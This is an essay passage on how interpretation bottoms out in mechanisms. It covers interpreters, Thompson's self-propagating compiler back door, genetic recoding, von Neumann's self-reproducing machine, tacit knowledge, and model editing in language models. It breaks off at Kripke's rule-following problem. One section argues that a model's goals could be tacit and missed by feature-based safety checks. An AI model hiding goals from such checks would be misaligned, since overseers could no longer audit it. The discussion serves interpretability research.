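John Searle thought the regress ended in abilities and habits, not in a language. In a 1980 paper he compared "cut the grass" with "cut the cake". Someone who goes at the lawn with a cake knife, or drives a mower over the cake, has misunderstood, although "cut" seems to have the same literal meaning in both orders. The speaker could add a sentence about which tool to use, but the listener could misunderstand that too. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle argued that people can understand such sentences only because they have a large set of abilities and habits that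 are not themselves representations. He named this set the Background. A beginner skier told to lean downhill tries to follow the instruction. Searle doubted a common theory that the expert follows the same instruction unconsciously and very fast. He thought it more likely that practice had built new pathways in the brain, so that the expert no longer needed the instruction in any form.

Fodor and Searle agreed that at some point a person just does the right thing because of how their brain is organised. They disagreed about nearly everything else in this area, and Searle became a leading critic of the idea that the mind is a computer program.

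### What the text of a program leaves out

If the final step in carrying out a code depends on how the machine is organised, even a very full description of a language may leave out something that the machine supplies. For example, computer scientists sometimes define a language by writing an interpreter for it, and they may write the interpreter in the same language. In *Definitional Interpreters for Higher-Order Programming Languages* (1972), John Reynolds showed that such a definition can leave open whether a function's argument is evaluated before the function starts running.

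The difference matters for a function that ignores its argument. Take these two definitions:

- seven(*x*) = 7
- forever() = forever()

The first function returns 7 whatever *x* is, and the second calls itself without end. Given seven(forever()), a machine that evaluates arguments first will never finish, because the call to forever() never returns. A machine that evaluates an argument only when the function uses it will return 7, because seven never uses its argument.

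Suppose a programmer looks for the answer in the interpreter, and finds this line about how to evaluate a function *f* with an argument *a*:

eval(*f*(*a*)) = apply(eval(*f*), eval(*a*))

The line appears to make the interpreter evaluate *f* and *a*, then apply one result to the other, but whether it evaluates *a* depends on the machine running it, because "apply" is also a function and eval(*a*) is one of its arguments. If the machine evaluates arguments first, it starts on eval(*a*) and gets stuck. If it leaves arguments until later, it starts on "apply", finds that the answer is 7, and never evaluates *a*. The interpreter takes on the evaluation order of the machine running it, so a programmer who did not already know the rule could not learn it from the text.

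Reynolds also showed how to repair the definition by rewriting the interpreter so that each step passes its result to another function, which specifies what to do next. The order of evaluation is then explicit in the text, and both kinds of machine give the same answer. But the new interpreter still relies on function calls, so only a machine that can already carry them out can run it.

In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described source code that omits a single number the program needs. The C compiler is itself written in C, and each version translates the next. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line, and the compiler has to replace this with the character's number. The part of the compiler's source that handles this amounts to "for \n, produce \n". The number comes from the compiled version of the previous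 compiler, which inserts it into the new one.

Thompson explained how such a line gets started, using \v, which stands for a vertical tab. A programmer cannot at first write "for \v, produce \v", because the existing compiler does not recognise \v. The programmer first writes "for \v, produce 11", since 11 is its ASCII number, and compiles that. The new compiler recognises \v, so the programmer can now change the line to "for \v, produce \v" and compile again. The 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiled version will contain it.

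Thompson used the same method to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that it would add a secret password to the Unix login program and copy both changes into any new compiler it translated. Then he removed the changes from the compiler's source, so anyone who read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong.

A 2019 LessWrong post, *the missing piece*, discusses whether people could recover a programming language from its compiler's source if every compiled program were lost. One commenter gives the example of a compiler whose only rule for "Pi" is to replace it with the value of Pi. The discussion also considers a source that uses "else" only in the passage on how to compile "else". A faulty compiler that always skipped such passages could then translate the source into another compiler with the same fault. The commenter still expects a team of good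 programmers to recover a sensible language, because most of the programs that would fit the source are absurd. The programmers would rely on their knowledge of mathematics and other languages, much as the finder of Hofstadter's plaque relies on knowing how to add.

Thompson's 11 is still a stored item rather than part of the wiring, but it has moved from a text that people read to one that a processor runs. His example shows how much the readable text can omit. The compiled program needs no further text because of how the processor is wired.

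### Codons and the molecules that match them

Living cells use a code that nobody designed. To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene, which is a stretch of DNA, into a similar molecule called messenger RNA. The RNA consists of four kinds of unit, abbreviated A, C, G and U, and the cell processes them in groups of three, called codons. Normally, 61 of the 64 possible codons each correspond to one of the twenty standard amino acids, the building blocks of proteins; UGU, for example, corresponds to cysteine. The other three mark the end of a protein.

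Nothing in the cell stores this table. The cell matches codons to amino acids in two separate steps, using small molecules called transfer RNAs. Each transfer RNA has three units at one end that stick to a particular codon, and a place for an amino acid at the other. In the first step, enzymes attach the amino acids. Each enzyme has a shape that fits one amino acid and the transfer RNAs that go with it. In the second step, the ribosome, a large molecular machine, moves along the messenger RNA and joins up the amino acids as their transfer RNAs fit the codons.

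The ribosome seems to have no way of checking that a transfer RNA is carrying the right amino acid. Chapeville, Lipmann and colleagues tested this in *On the Role of Soluble Ribonucleic Acid in Coding for Amino Acids* (1962). They let enzymes attach cysteine to its usual transfer RNA, then used a nickel catalyst to remove the sulphur, which turned the cysteine into alanine while it was still attached. They added the altered molecules to a bacterial extract, along with an artificial RNA made of U and G that normally leads the extract to build cysteine, but not alanine, into proteins. The extract now built in alanine where cysteine should have gone. The codons had matched the transfer RNA regardless of which amino acid it carried. A year later, von Ehrenstein, Weisblum and Benzer obtained the same kind of substitution in rabbit haemoglobin.

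More recently, biologists have changed the code in living bacteria. They could not simply change what a codon produces, because the codon occurs in thousands of places and most of the cell's proteins would come out wrong. Fredens and colleagues (2019), in *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome*, therefore built a genome in which other codons with the same effect replaced two of the six codons for serine and one of the three end markers. This took 18,214 replacements. Robertson and colleagues (2021) then deleted the transfer RNAs that matched the two unused serine codons, which left the codons free for other amino acids. Nyerges and colleagues (2023), in *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer*, supplied transfer RNAs that matched those codons but carried leucine. The effect of the codon UCG now depends on the strain:

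| Bacterium | What UCG adds to a protein |
|---|---|
| Ordinary *E. coli* | Serine |
| Recoded strain without the matching transfer RNAs | Nothing, and the ribosome stalls |
| The same strain with an added enzyme and transfer RNA | An amino acid not found in natural proteins |
| Strain with the leucine-carrying transfer RNAs | Leucine |

In 2025 Grome and colleagues described a strain that uses only one of the three end markers, and Robertson and colleagues described one that uses only 57 codons in total, after more than 101,000 changes to its genome. Some natural cells also depart from the standard table. UGA normally marks the end of a protein, but in human mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, it adds the amino acid tryptophan.

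These results are good evidence that the machinery determines what a codon produces. If UCG had a chemical affinity for serine strong enough to select it without help, changing the transfer RNAs would have made no difference.

### A code for the parts that decode it

The enzymes that load the transfer RNAs are proteins, so the cell's DNA contains genes for them. The gene for the enzyme that attaches serine includes codons for serine, so a cell must already have some of the enzyme to make more. In 1974 Karl Popper called this a baffling circle, and it looks like the circle of definitions in a dictionary.

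But an enzyme only has to be present to work, unlike a definition, which a reader has to understand before using. Enzymes that the cell made yesterday produce the ones it will use tomorrow, without anything understanding their genes. When a bacterium divides, each daughter gets working enzymes, ribosomes and transfer RNAs as well as a copy of the DNA, so the apparent circle is really a long line of generations. DNA alone would not be enough to start one. When Daniel Gibson and colleagues assembled a complete bacterial genome from synthetic pieces in 2010, they had to transplant it into a living cell of a related species, whose machinery made the first proteins from it.

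The first decoding machinery cannot have come from genes that it decoded, and how it arose is an open problem in biology. The part of the ribosome that joins amino acids is made of RNA, not protein, which suggests that early cells could have made proteins before they had protein enzymes. But not knowing how the machinery arose does not imply an infinite regress or affect how present-day cells work.

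John von Neumann had worked out the logic of this arrangement by 1948, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) describes his question as whether reproduction needs some kind of life force or a mechanism could do it. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he also wanted a definition of reproduction that would exclude simple cases such as crystal growth. He imagined a machine in a room full of spare parts that builds another machine like itself from those parts.

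Giving a machine a complete description of itself to copy from leads to an infinite regress. The new machine also needs a description if it is to reproduce, so the original description would have to include a description of itself, and so on. Biologists once faced a similar problem with the theory that every egg or sperm contains a tiny, fully formed animal, which would need still tinier animals inside it.

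Von Neumann avoided this by using the description in two ways. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the parts of his machine as a constructor *A*, a copier *B*, a controller *C* and a tape. The tape φ(*X*) holds a coded description of some machine *X*. In the lines below, the right-hand side shows what the parts on the left produce:

- *A* + φ(*X*) → *X*
- *B* + φ(*X*) → φ(*X*)
- *A* + *B* + *C* + φ(*X*) → *X* + φ(*X*)

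The constructor follows the description and builds *X*. The copier duplicates the tape, symbol by symbol, regardless of what it describes. The controller makes them work in turn and puts the new tape into the new machine. Now let *X* be the machine *A* + *B* + *C* itself:

*A* + *B* + *C* + φ(*A* + *B* + *C*) → *A* + *B* + *C* + φ(*A* + *B* + *C*)

The tape describes the three parts but not itself. It doesn't need to, because the copier duplicates it. Cells work similarly. Ribosomes and transfer RNAs use a gene to build a protein, while separate enzymes copy the DNA without regard to codons. These enzymes copy TCG, the DNA form of the codon UCG, the same way whether the strain translates it as serine or leucine.

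This arrangement also allows evolution. If an accident adds a description of some extra part *E* to the tape, the constructor builds *E* into the offspring and the copier passes the longer tape on. Accidental changes to the machinery usually aren't inherited, because the tape does not record them. A commenter on *the missing piece* describes an exception, a robot arm with a defect that makes it build arms with the same defect. Like Thompson's back door, the defect would persist through the generations while the tape stayed the same.

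### Szangolies's self-reading symbols

Since 2015 the physicist Jochen Szangolies has tried to turn von Neumann's design into a theory of meaning. He proposes a picture that is its own viewer, to avoid the need for a homunculus who looks at pictures in the head. He imagines that some patterns of brain activity are like von Neumann's machines, each with an active part and a tape that describes it. Signals from the senses alter the tape, so the pattern's next generation has a new component that depends on what is in front of the person. The pattern can use its own tape, so this information can also guide what it does. For example, it might produce another pattern that makes the hand reach for an apple.

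No separate viewer has to look at the pattern, so the regress of understanding stops if brains contain such patterns, though there is little direct evidence that they do. Even if they do, we still need to explain why the new component is about an apple. In his early papers, Szangolies answered that a state is about whatever its resulting action needs to succeed. For example, reaching out and biting works only if an apple is there. But an action usually depends on many things. Making apple sauce requires a working stove as well as an apple, yet the cook's perception of the apple is not about the stove.

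Szangolies has acknowledged the problem and suggested that the object represented must both cause the pattern and be necessary for the action. An odd-shaped pear might cause the apple pattern but will not make apple sauce, and the stove is necessary for the sauce but does not cause the pattern, so of the three only the apple meets both conditions. This is an improvement, but any fruit that looked and cooked like an apple would also meet them. The improvement also comes from appealing to causes and successful actions, which a theory could do without any self-copying patterns. In later papers, Szangolies gives conscious experience a role in determining what a pattern represents.

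### Which reading is correct

Suppose the programmer who added \v to the C compiler had typed 12 instead of 11. In ASCII, 12 is the number for starting a new page. The compiler would have worked, the 12 would have disappeared from the source, and every later compiler would have inherited it. We would call this a mistake because the programmer meant to follow the ASCII standard. The processor would have handled the 12 just as it handles the 11, so we cannot tell from its wiring which number is right. A commenter on *Created Already In Motion* made a related point about reasoning, that having to start somewhere does not guarantee starting in the right place.

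Fodor's machine-language reply has the same gap. It explains how a brain could use the basic symbols of Mentalese, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the theory does not explain how those symbols come to stand for anything. A brain might be built to use a symbol in all the ways appropriate for thoughts about cats, and we could still ask what connects the symbol to cats.

In *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, Hofstadter appeals to agreement. He supposes that jukeboxes are natural objects found all over the universe, and that the buttons A-5 play the same song on every one. People would then be inclined to call that song the meaning of "A-5". Similarly, he argues, if intelligent beings everywhere respond to a message in the same way, we can treat the meaning as belonging to the message. He compares this with mass, which physicists ascribe to an object itself because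 it stays the same when the object's weight changes from planet to planet. But he sees a danger of circularity. If we count beings as intelligent only when they get the same meaning from a message as we do, their agreement with us proves nothing. He does not discuss the possibility that everyone might make the same mistake, as C compilers would if every one of them had inherited the 12.

Some of the machinery in cells appears to correct errors. The enzyme that handles the amino acid isoleucine sometimes picks up valine, which is slightly smaller, and a second site on the enzyme removes most of the valine before it can end up in a protein. Physically, the enzyme only attaches some valine and removes most of it. Calling the remaining valine a mistake assumes that the enzyme is *for* attaching isoleucine, and its present structure does not obviously show that.

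Nyerges and colleagues designed the leucine strain to resist viruses. An ordinary virus has UCG in its genes at many places where its proteins need serine. When it infects this strain, the cell puts in leucine instead and the proteins fail. Whether the cell has misread the virus's genes depends on the standard used. It has if the standard is set by the virus's ancestors, whose proteins worked because UCG led to serine, but not if it is set by the cell's own genes and transfer RNAs, under which UCG leads to leucine. A biologist who knew the position of every molecule in the cell could predict exactly which protein it would make, but would still have to decide which standard to apply.

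## Explicit, implicit and tacit content

The adding circuit in an Intel 8080 produces a carry whenever at least two of its three inputs are 1. The chip stores no statement of this rule, but an engineer explaining the chip's answers would probably mention it. Does the chip itself have the rule as content, or is the rule only part of the engineer's description? The answer bears on premise 2 of the regress argument, that every interpretation is itself a stored item. If a system's organisation can have content that isn't stated in any stored item, an interpretation might be content of that kind.

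### Dennett's three kinds

In *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983), Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. Chandler's *On Being Inexplicit* (2000) quotes Dennett's definition of explicit representation. A system represents information explicitly if it contains a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, that has an interpretation and is located where it matters to how the system works. The system must also have a mechanism for reading the object. A sentence on a disk that the computer cannot open would not count.

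Content is implicit if it follows logically from what a system represents explicitly. In an example from Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if it has never put the two sentences together.

Dennett admitted that he had given tacit representation only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he mostly pointed to examples. His main example, a pocket calculator, explicitly represents the question, the answer and some interim results. But when it works out 2 + 2, it does not look up a statement that 2 + 2 = 4, and nothing it stores implies one. Its engineers built the circuits so that the answers would conform to arithmetic. Spitzer generalises from this case that a tacit representation is whatever gives a system some disposition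 without the system consulting it. A calculator that found each sum in a stored table would instead use the table's entries as explicit representations.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as explicit content. In a printed phone book, each subscriber's entry has its own vehicle, a printed line, but finding the name that goes with a number means reading half the book on average. Philosophers can therefore dispute whether the book explicitly represents who owns the number. According to Andy Clark, among others, content is explicit if the system can use it easily and in many different ways. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects that this confuses a fact about the vehicle with a fact about what the system can do. On Steiner's own view, explicit content needs a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying it. The structure may be a pattern across many neurons,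 some of which may also belong to other patterns, but a structure that carries several contents at once carries none of them explicitly.

A trained neural network may name the capital of France at once, using weights that also help it answer thousands of other questions. Its knowledge of the capital is explicit on Clark's view but not on Steiner's. Steiner's usage has the advantage of distinguishing whether a content has its own vehicle from how quickly the system can use that content.

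The difficulty with implicit content is that what a system's stored sentences imply may have no effect on anything the system does. The rules of chess and the starting position together imply whether White can force a win, but a program that stores both cannot produce the answer. Chandler makes this point about Dennett's example of four people who learn in different ways of a murder in Trafalgar Square. Each has stored different information, but in every case it implies that there was a murder, and all four will say so if asked. Chandler replies that they give the same answer because each can derive the conclusion when prompted.

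If so, implicit content explains behaviour only in a system that can draw inferences, and Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" shows that storing more sentences does not provide that ability. Even Jerry Fodor, who held that a thought must have an explicit vehicle to cause anything, accepted that a system must carry out some of its rules through hard-wired processes. The dispute about tacit content is about whether those processes also have content.

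### The chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett reports a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to an opponent, who can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contains many explicit representations, but none of them means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

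Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, first rules out an uninteresting explanation of why a chess program might habitually bring its queen out early. The program might have a rule that, in certain circumstances, makes deploying the highest-rated available piece a goal. If those circumstances often arose in the opening, when that piece is the queen, the running system would regularly construct the goal "deploy the queen". The content would then be explicit, even though no line of the program mentioned bringing the queen out early. Cummins then describes three ways in which a program he calls CHESS could have the habit without ever constructing that goal.

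One form of implicit content depends on the *flow of control*, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. Cummins introduces this idea with a system that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction "check the capacitors", it has the information that the power supply is working, though no item in its memory represents this. The information can be false, because the system will also go on to the capacitors if a faulty test passes a dead power supply.

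CHESS might similarly consider its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and evaluate queen moves only if it finds no acceptable move with another piece. This order could bring the queen out far too soon, even though it seems likely to do the opposite. Suppose the designers wrote the scoring of moves mainly for later stages of the game and gave high marks to aggressive moves. The less valuable pieces can make few aggressive moves in the opening, so the program would reject all their moves and turn to the queen.

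In another version, the content depends on the surroundings. Cummins imagines giving someone directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions do not include his address, and nobody could deduce it from them, even knowing the starting address. To find out where he lives, a person would have to follow them, either through the streets or on a detailed map. Yet the directions can be wrong, and a visitor who follows them to the bus depot can rightly complain. For CHESS, the surroundings are its opponents. The program might follow a poor plan for controlling the centre of the board, which good players exploit until CHESS can protect its knights only by moving its queen. Cummins remarks that the early queen move is then the opponent's goal.

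Finally, CHESS might execute an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. It would then have the rule in its program but would never construct a representation of the rule while playing.

| Version of CHESS | Why the queen comes out early | One way to end the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit goal | The running program constructs the goal "deploy the queen" | Change the rule that makes it construct the goal |
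| Flow of control | The program rejects its other pieces too readily in the opening | Score opening moves differently |
| Surroundings | Good opponents leave it no other way to protect its knights | Play it against weaker opponents |
| Executed rule | An instruction makes it move the queen | Rewrite the instruction |

The designer's remark fits all four versions, so a person who relied on it would correctly predict that the queen will come out early, without knowing which version they were facing. They would go wrong if the circumstances changed. For example, only the version that depends on its surroundings would drop the habit against poor players.

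Another remark, "It thinks its cheap pieces are no use for attacking", also fits. It predicts much the same opening moves and is closer to what happens in the flow-of-control version. Chandler prefers to say that the program *wants* its queen out early, because getting it out is the function of the program's behaviour. But in Cummins's flow-of-control version the early queen move is an unintended side effect, and the designer in Dennett's story was complaining about a flaw, which is a poor candidate for a function.

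### Executing a rule and knowing it

Cummins thinks it is a mistake to say that CHESS believes or knows a rule that it merely executes. He points out that a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch", and we don't say that it knows how to stretch. He contrasts the rule with what CHESS represents, such as the positions of the pieces. CHESS can use those representations as premises when working out a move and, if it can learn, check them against evidence. It cannot do either with the instruction about the queen.

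Cummins argues that CHESS does not read its program's text, so it is no objection that the instruction is written there, probably on a disk. A different program, the interpreter, reads the text and makes the computer behave as CHESS. If engineers built CHESS directly into circuits, it would play the same way without any text.

Cummins gives another example to show that the difference matters in practice. Suppose FIXIT, a system for repairing appliances, uses the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in." Most people start instead from the belief "If the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start" and infer that they should check the plug, which takes longer and leaves room for different mistakes. FIXIT would check the plug whether its rule was stored in memory or was an instruction it executed. Cummins allows that FIXIT knows what to do in the first case, but denies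 that it knows the rule in the second.

The rubber band example shows that a system can behave in accordance with a rule without knowing the rule. Cummins still holds that CHESS has *inexplicit information*, which it does not represent but which we can correctly attribute to it. He thinks cognitive science depends on such information more than its practitioners officially admit. A system's knowledge can affect its behaviour only because the system executes some instructions.

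A rule can also have one of Cummins's two marks of knowledge without the other. When a neural network makes an error in training, the training procedure adjusts its weights, so the rules it comes to execute respond to evidence. The network may still be unable to use those rules as premises in reasoning. Cummins was writing about hand-written programs, in which a rule that the program merely executes usually stays fixed until a programmer changes it.

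An account of tacit content can exclude the rubber band. Chandler describes one way to do this, which Fred Dretske used for a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. The rat has an internal state that indicates the light and another that indicates its hunger, but none that represents the fact that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske allowed that the rat tacitly believes this, because the belief connects states that already have content. A rubber band has no such states to connect, because pulling and stretching do not represent anything. A planet moving in accordance with Kepler's laws has none either.

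Spitzer relies on function instead, following Dretske's view that a representation must carry information and have the function of carrying it. She thinks a calculator's circuits meet both conditions because they contain information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them for that purpose. She extends this to the female cricket, which finds a mate by turning towards his song. The tube that carries sound through the cricket's body transmits the song of its own species especially well, and each burst of song sets off another turn and a few more steps. Clark cites the cricket as an animal that manages without anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that its body tacitly represents how to find a mate.

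It is not clear what this reply adds. We already know how the tube and the turning mechanism lead the cricket to her mate, and saying that they also represent how to get there does not improve the explanation. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, argues against the tacit notion in general. The opening chapter of the same book, *Demands on a representational theory*, explains that many researchers are willing to say that any internal organisation that causes a system's performance represents the system's know-how. If they are right, nobody could imagine an account of the mind without representations, since any mechanism would count as a representation. We would then learn almost nothing about minds from the claim that they work by means of representations.

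### One cause or many

A useful notion of tacit knowledge therefore has to exclude some mechanisms that produce the right behaviour. W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem for Noam Chomsky's proposal that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. Different sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says, and Quine asked what makes one set the right one if the speaker cannot state any of them.

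Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the problem with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit the rule that pointed ears mean "cat" and floppy ears mean "dog", but fit a rule about slit and round pupils equally well. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better. But this would only improve our description of the network's behaviour, without showing what inside the network produces it.

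The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed that a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state or mechanism causally explains all the transitions from input to output that the rule covers. On their account, a system that produces each transition separately conforms to the rule but does not know it.

Two devices add one-digit numbers correctly. The first stores a table with 100 entries, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. The second works out the last digit and has a separate part that puts a 1 in front whenever the total reaches 10. If an engineer changes the table's entry for 7 + 5 from 12 to 13, that answer becomes wrong and the other 99 stay right. If the engineer disconnects the part that supplies the 1 in the second device, 7 + 5 comes out as 2 and 8 + 6 as 4. All 45 sums that should reach 10 or more are now too small by 10, and the other 55 are still correct. In the second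 device, the part that supplies the 1 was a common cause of those 45 answers, whereas the table stores each answer separately.

Davies calls the processing in such a device *causally systematic*, but only relative to a given pattern in the inputs and outputs. The pattern must be specified because the table's answers also have a common cause, the single mechanism that finds the entry for each pair of numbers. Damage to that mechanism could spoil all 100 answers. So the table is systematic relative to the pattern "give the answer listed for this pair", but not relative to the pattern of carrying.

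Budding sets out three conditions that Davies placed on tacit knowledge:

- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- *Causal systematicity.* Where several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism brings them about.
- *Syntactic structure.* The inputs involved share a physical property, and this property is what sets the common mechanism going.

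These conditions partly answer Ramsey. A system can behave perfectly and still fail them, so crediting it with tacit knowledge means making a claim about its internal structure that an experiment could refute. Ramsey could still say that the experiment reveals a common cause, and that calling the cause "knowledge" adds nothing. Budding largely avoids this dispute by leaving open whether "knowledge" is appropriate. She keeps Davies's term because others in the field use it.

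However, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is a seriously limited answer to the regress, because the condition of semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to have content already. In the adding device, some pattern of voltages has to stand for 7 before we can say that the device knows a rule about 7. We can identify the rule that connects the items, given what they mean, by finding a common cause, but this doesn't explain what gives them that meaning. It also doesn't settle whether the device is adding or following a rival rule that agrees with addition on every sum it can do.

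### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Davies developed his account with neural networks in mind. He concluded that networks with distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern across many units, could not meet the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network may represent coffee by one pattern in "drinking coffee" and by a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee have no single property in common, nothing guarantees that they will set off the same mechanism.

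Budding argues that language models can meet a weaker condition. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that places it in a space of many dimensions. Words with similar meanings tend to be close together. Budding proposes that this closeness can replace Davies's shared property, because nearby inputs tend to go through the same processing.

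For phrases that share a word, she could have made a stronger claim. In the usual design, the embedding of "coffee" is the same whatever words surround it, and the model adds the influence of context in later layers. The two phrases about coffee therefore share a property when they enter the model. The weaker condition, nearness, is needed for inputs that express the same meaning in different words, such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that opened in Paris in 1889". Nearness is less reliable than a shared property because two nearby points can fall on opposite sides of a boundary where the model's behaviour changes. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model processes them in the same way.

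The model easily meets the condition of semantic description, because its inputs and outputs are words with conventional meanings. But "Paris" gets its meaning from people's use of English, and Davies's account doesn't settle whether the word means anything to the model itself. That question would remain open even if we could use Davies's conditions to establish that one mechanism produces the model's various answers about the Eiffel Tower.

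### Finding and changing a stored fact

Budding cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), as evidence of causal systematicity. They studied early language models that completed sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". To find where a model stored the answer, they used a method called *causal tracing*. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations bit by bit to see which ones brought the right answer back. The most important ones included activations in the middle layers' MLPs (multilayer perceptrons).

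Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work as a memory. An MLP receives a *key*, a pattern of activation that identifies the subject, and returns a *value*, a pattern that represents some of the subject's properties. In simplified form, a matrix of weights *W* turns the key *k* into the value *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*. To change the fact, an engineer needs new weights that turn the same key into a different value, *v*\*. The simplest suitable change is:

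*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *v*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives *v* + (*v*\* − *v*), which is *v*\*, as required. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is why Meng and colleagues call their method rank-one model editing (ROME). Their version of the change is more refined.

The formula also shows why an edit can have side effects. If *u* is the key for some other subject, the edit changes the value retrieved for *u* by (*v*\* − *v*)(*k*ᵀ*u*) / (*k*ᵀ*k*). This is zero only if the two keys are at right angles. If the key for Notre-Dame overlaps with the key for the Eiffel Tower, editing the model to place the tower in Rome will also alter what it retrieves about the cathedral.

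Meng and colleagues measured how well their edits carried over to paraphrases of the original sentence and left unrelated facts unchanged. The edits did well on both measures, though not perfectly. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. She argues that if a model had memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, changing one should have left the others unchanged, just as changing one entry in a table of sums leaves the other entries unchanged.

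Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that edits in other places succeeded about as well as edits in the places that causal tracing had picked out. The place where a fact seemed to be stored was therefore a poor guide to where an engineer could change it. Budding concludes that tracing may not reliably find the common cause, or that the common cause may extend over several layers.

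The finding also weakens the inference from successful edits to tacit knowledge. A device could have memorised separate answers to twenty questions about the Eiffel Tower. If an engineer adds a filter that replaces the answer with "Rome" whenever the question contains the words "Eiffel Tower", all twenty answers change together and answers about other buildings stay the same, so the edit does well on both of Meng and colleagues' measures. But the twenty answers had no common cause until the engineer added one. An edit to a language model might likewise add an influence that overrides whatever produced the old answers. This possibility is harder to dismiss because edits succeed in so many different places.

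Disabling a component is a better test than inserting a new fact. If removing part of the model makes all its answers about the tower fail but leaves other answers intact, the model must already have been using that part for all the answers about the tower. Causal tracing is closer to this kind of test, since it restores the model's own activations. But many networks have several parts with similar functions, so the answers might survive the loss of a part that normally contributes to all of them.

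### Knowledge without a feature of its own

Many interpretability researchers look for features, meaning directions in activation space, and they have found many that respond to recognisable things, such as a particular language or landmark. Some have hoped eventually to list all of a model's features and check the list for anything dangerous. This check would be complete only if all of the model's content were explicit, with a separate direction for each piece of knowledge and each goal. Some interpretability researchers reject this assumption, for reasons that resemble Dennett's.

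Explaining every ability by an explicit representation leads to a regress. Finding a direction that is active whenever a model is reading Arabic does not explain how the model recognises Arabic. The parts of the network that activate the direction may respond only to the letters, or also to the grammar, and a further "Arabic" feature inside those parts would leave the same thing to explain. Similarly, a chess-playing network may well represent the board explicitly. It could also have a feature for the rule about how knights move, but something would still have to apply that rule to the board. The network could do without the feature if its circuits led it to consider the right squares.

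The chess program AlphaZero is another example. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions as it searches through possible continuations. Suppose it ranks one move above another because the continuations after the first received better evaluations. The program has explicit scores for both moves. A human commentator might explain that the rejected move would have left the king exposed twenty moves later, but AlphaZero need not contain any state with that content, because its ranking comes from the whole search.

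Goals might be tacit in the same way. Many animals have a large collection of separate habits that together tend to increase the number of their surviving offspring, though few if any of these animals represent that outcome. A model could likewise pursue some end reliably without having a feature that represents it.

These cases show that a system can have such knowledge or goals, but not how common such knowledge and goals are in language models. The success of the search for features is good evidence that models represent many things explicitly. It is much weaker evidence that they represent everything that way, since a method that looks for directions will find only the content that has them. Similarly, a list of every representation in the chess program that Dennett described would include nothing about bringing the queen out early, though a few games against the program would reveal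 the habit. Evans and Davies's approach allows for content without a direction, because the common cause behind a set of answers may be a circuit that runs through many layers, and no direction in any one layer has to stand for the rule.

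## Whether dispositions and mechanisms fix which rule is followed

An engineer can trace all of a device's answers to one mechanism without learning whether the device is adding or following another rule that gives the same answers. Saul Kripke turned this into a general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He develops Wittgenstein's remarks on rules into an imaginary sceptic's argument that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Kripke does not fully endorse the argument and suspects that Wittgenstein would not have approved of it, so philosophers often attribute it to "Kripkenstein".

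### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she did in the past, she should answer 5. Perhaps she has always used the word for a different function, *quus*:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The number need not be 57, because everyone has done only finitely many sums and the sceptic can always pick a number larger than any that came up in them.

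The sceptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and doubts only that Jones used "plus" to mean addition. The sceptic also grants her a perfect memory of everything she has done and thought, so the doubt does not depend on her having forgotten something. Kripke calls the suggestion that she did not mean addition wild, and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two demands on this fact. It must make it true that she meant addition, and it must make 125 the answer she ought to give.

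Jones could reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. But she, like Wittgenstein's pupil, might have meant something unusual by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. Quounting is the same as counting, except that it always gives 5 for a heap made from two others, one of which had 57 or more marbles. If Jones explains "count" by a further rule, the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too.

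Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that the symbols of a language of thought would also have conditions of correct use, so the sceptic can ask the same question about a rule stored in Jones's head.

### What Jones would say

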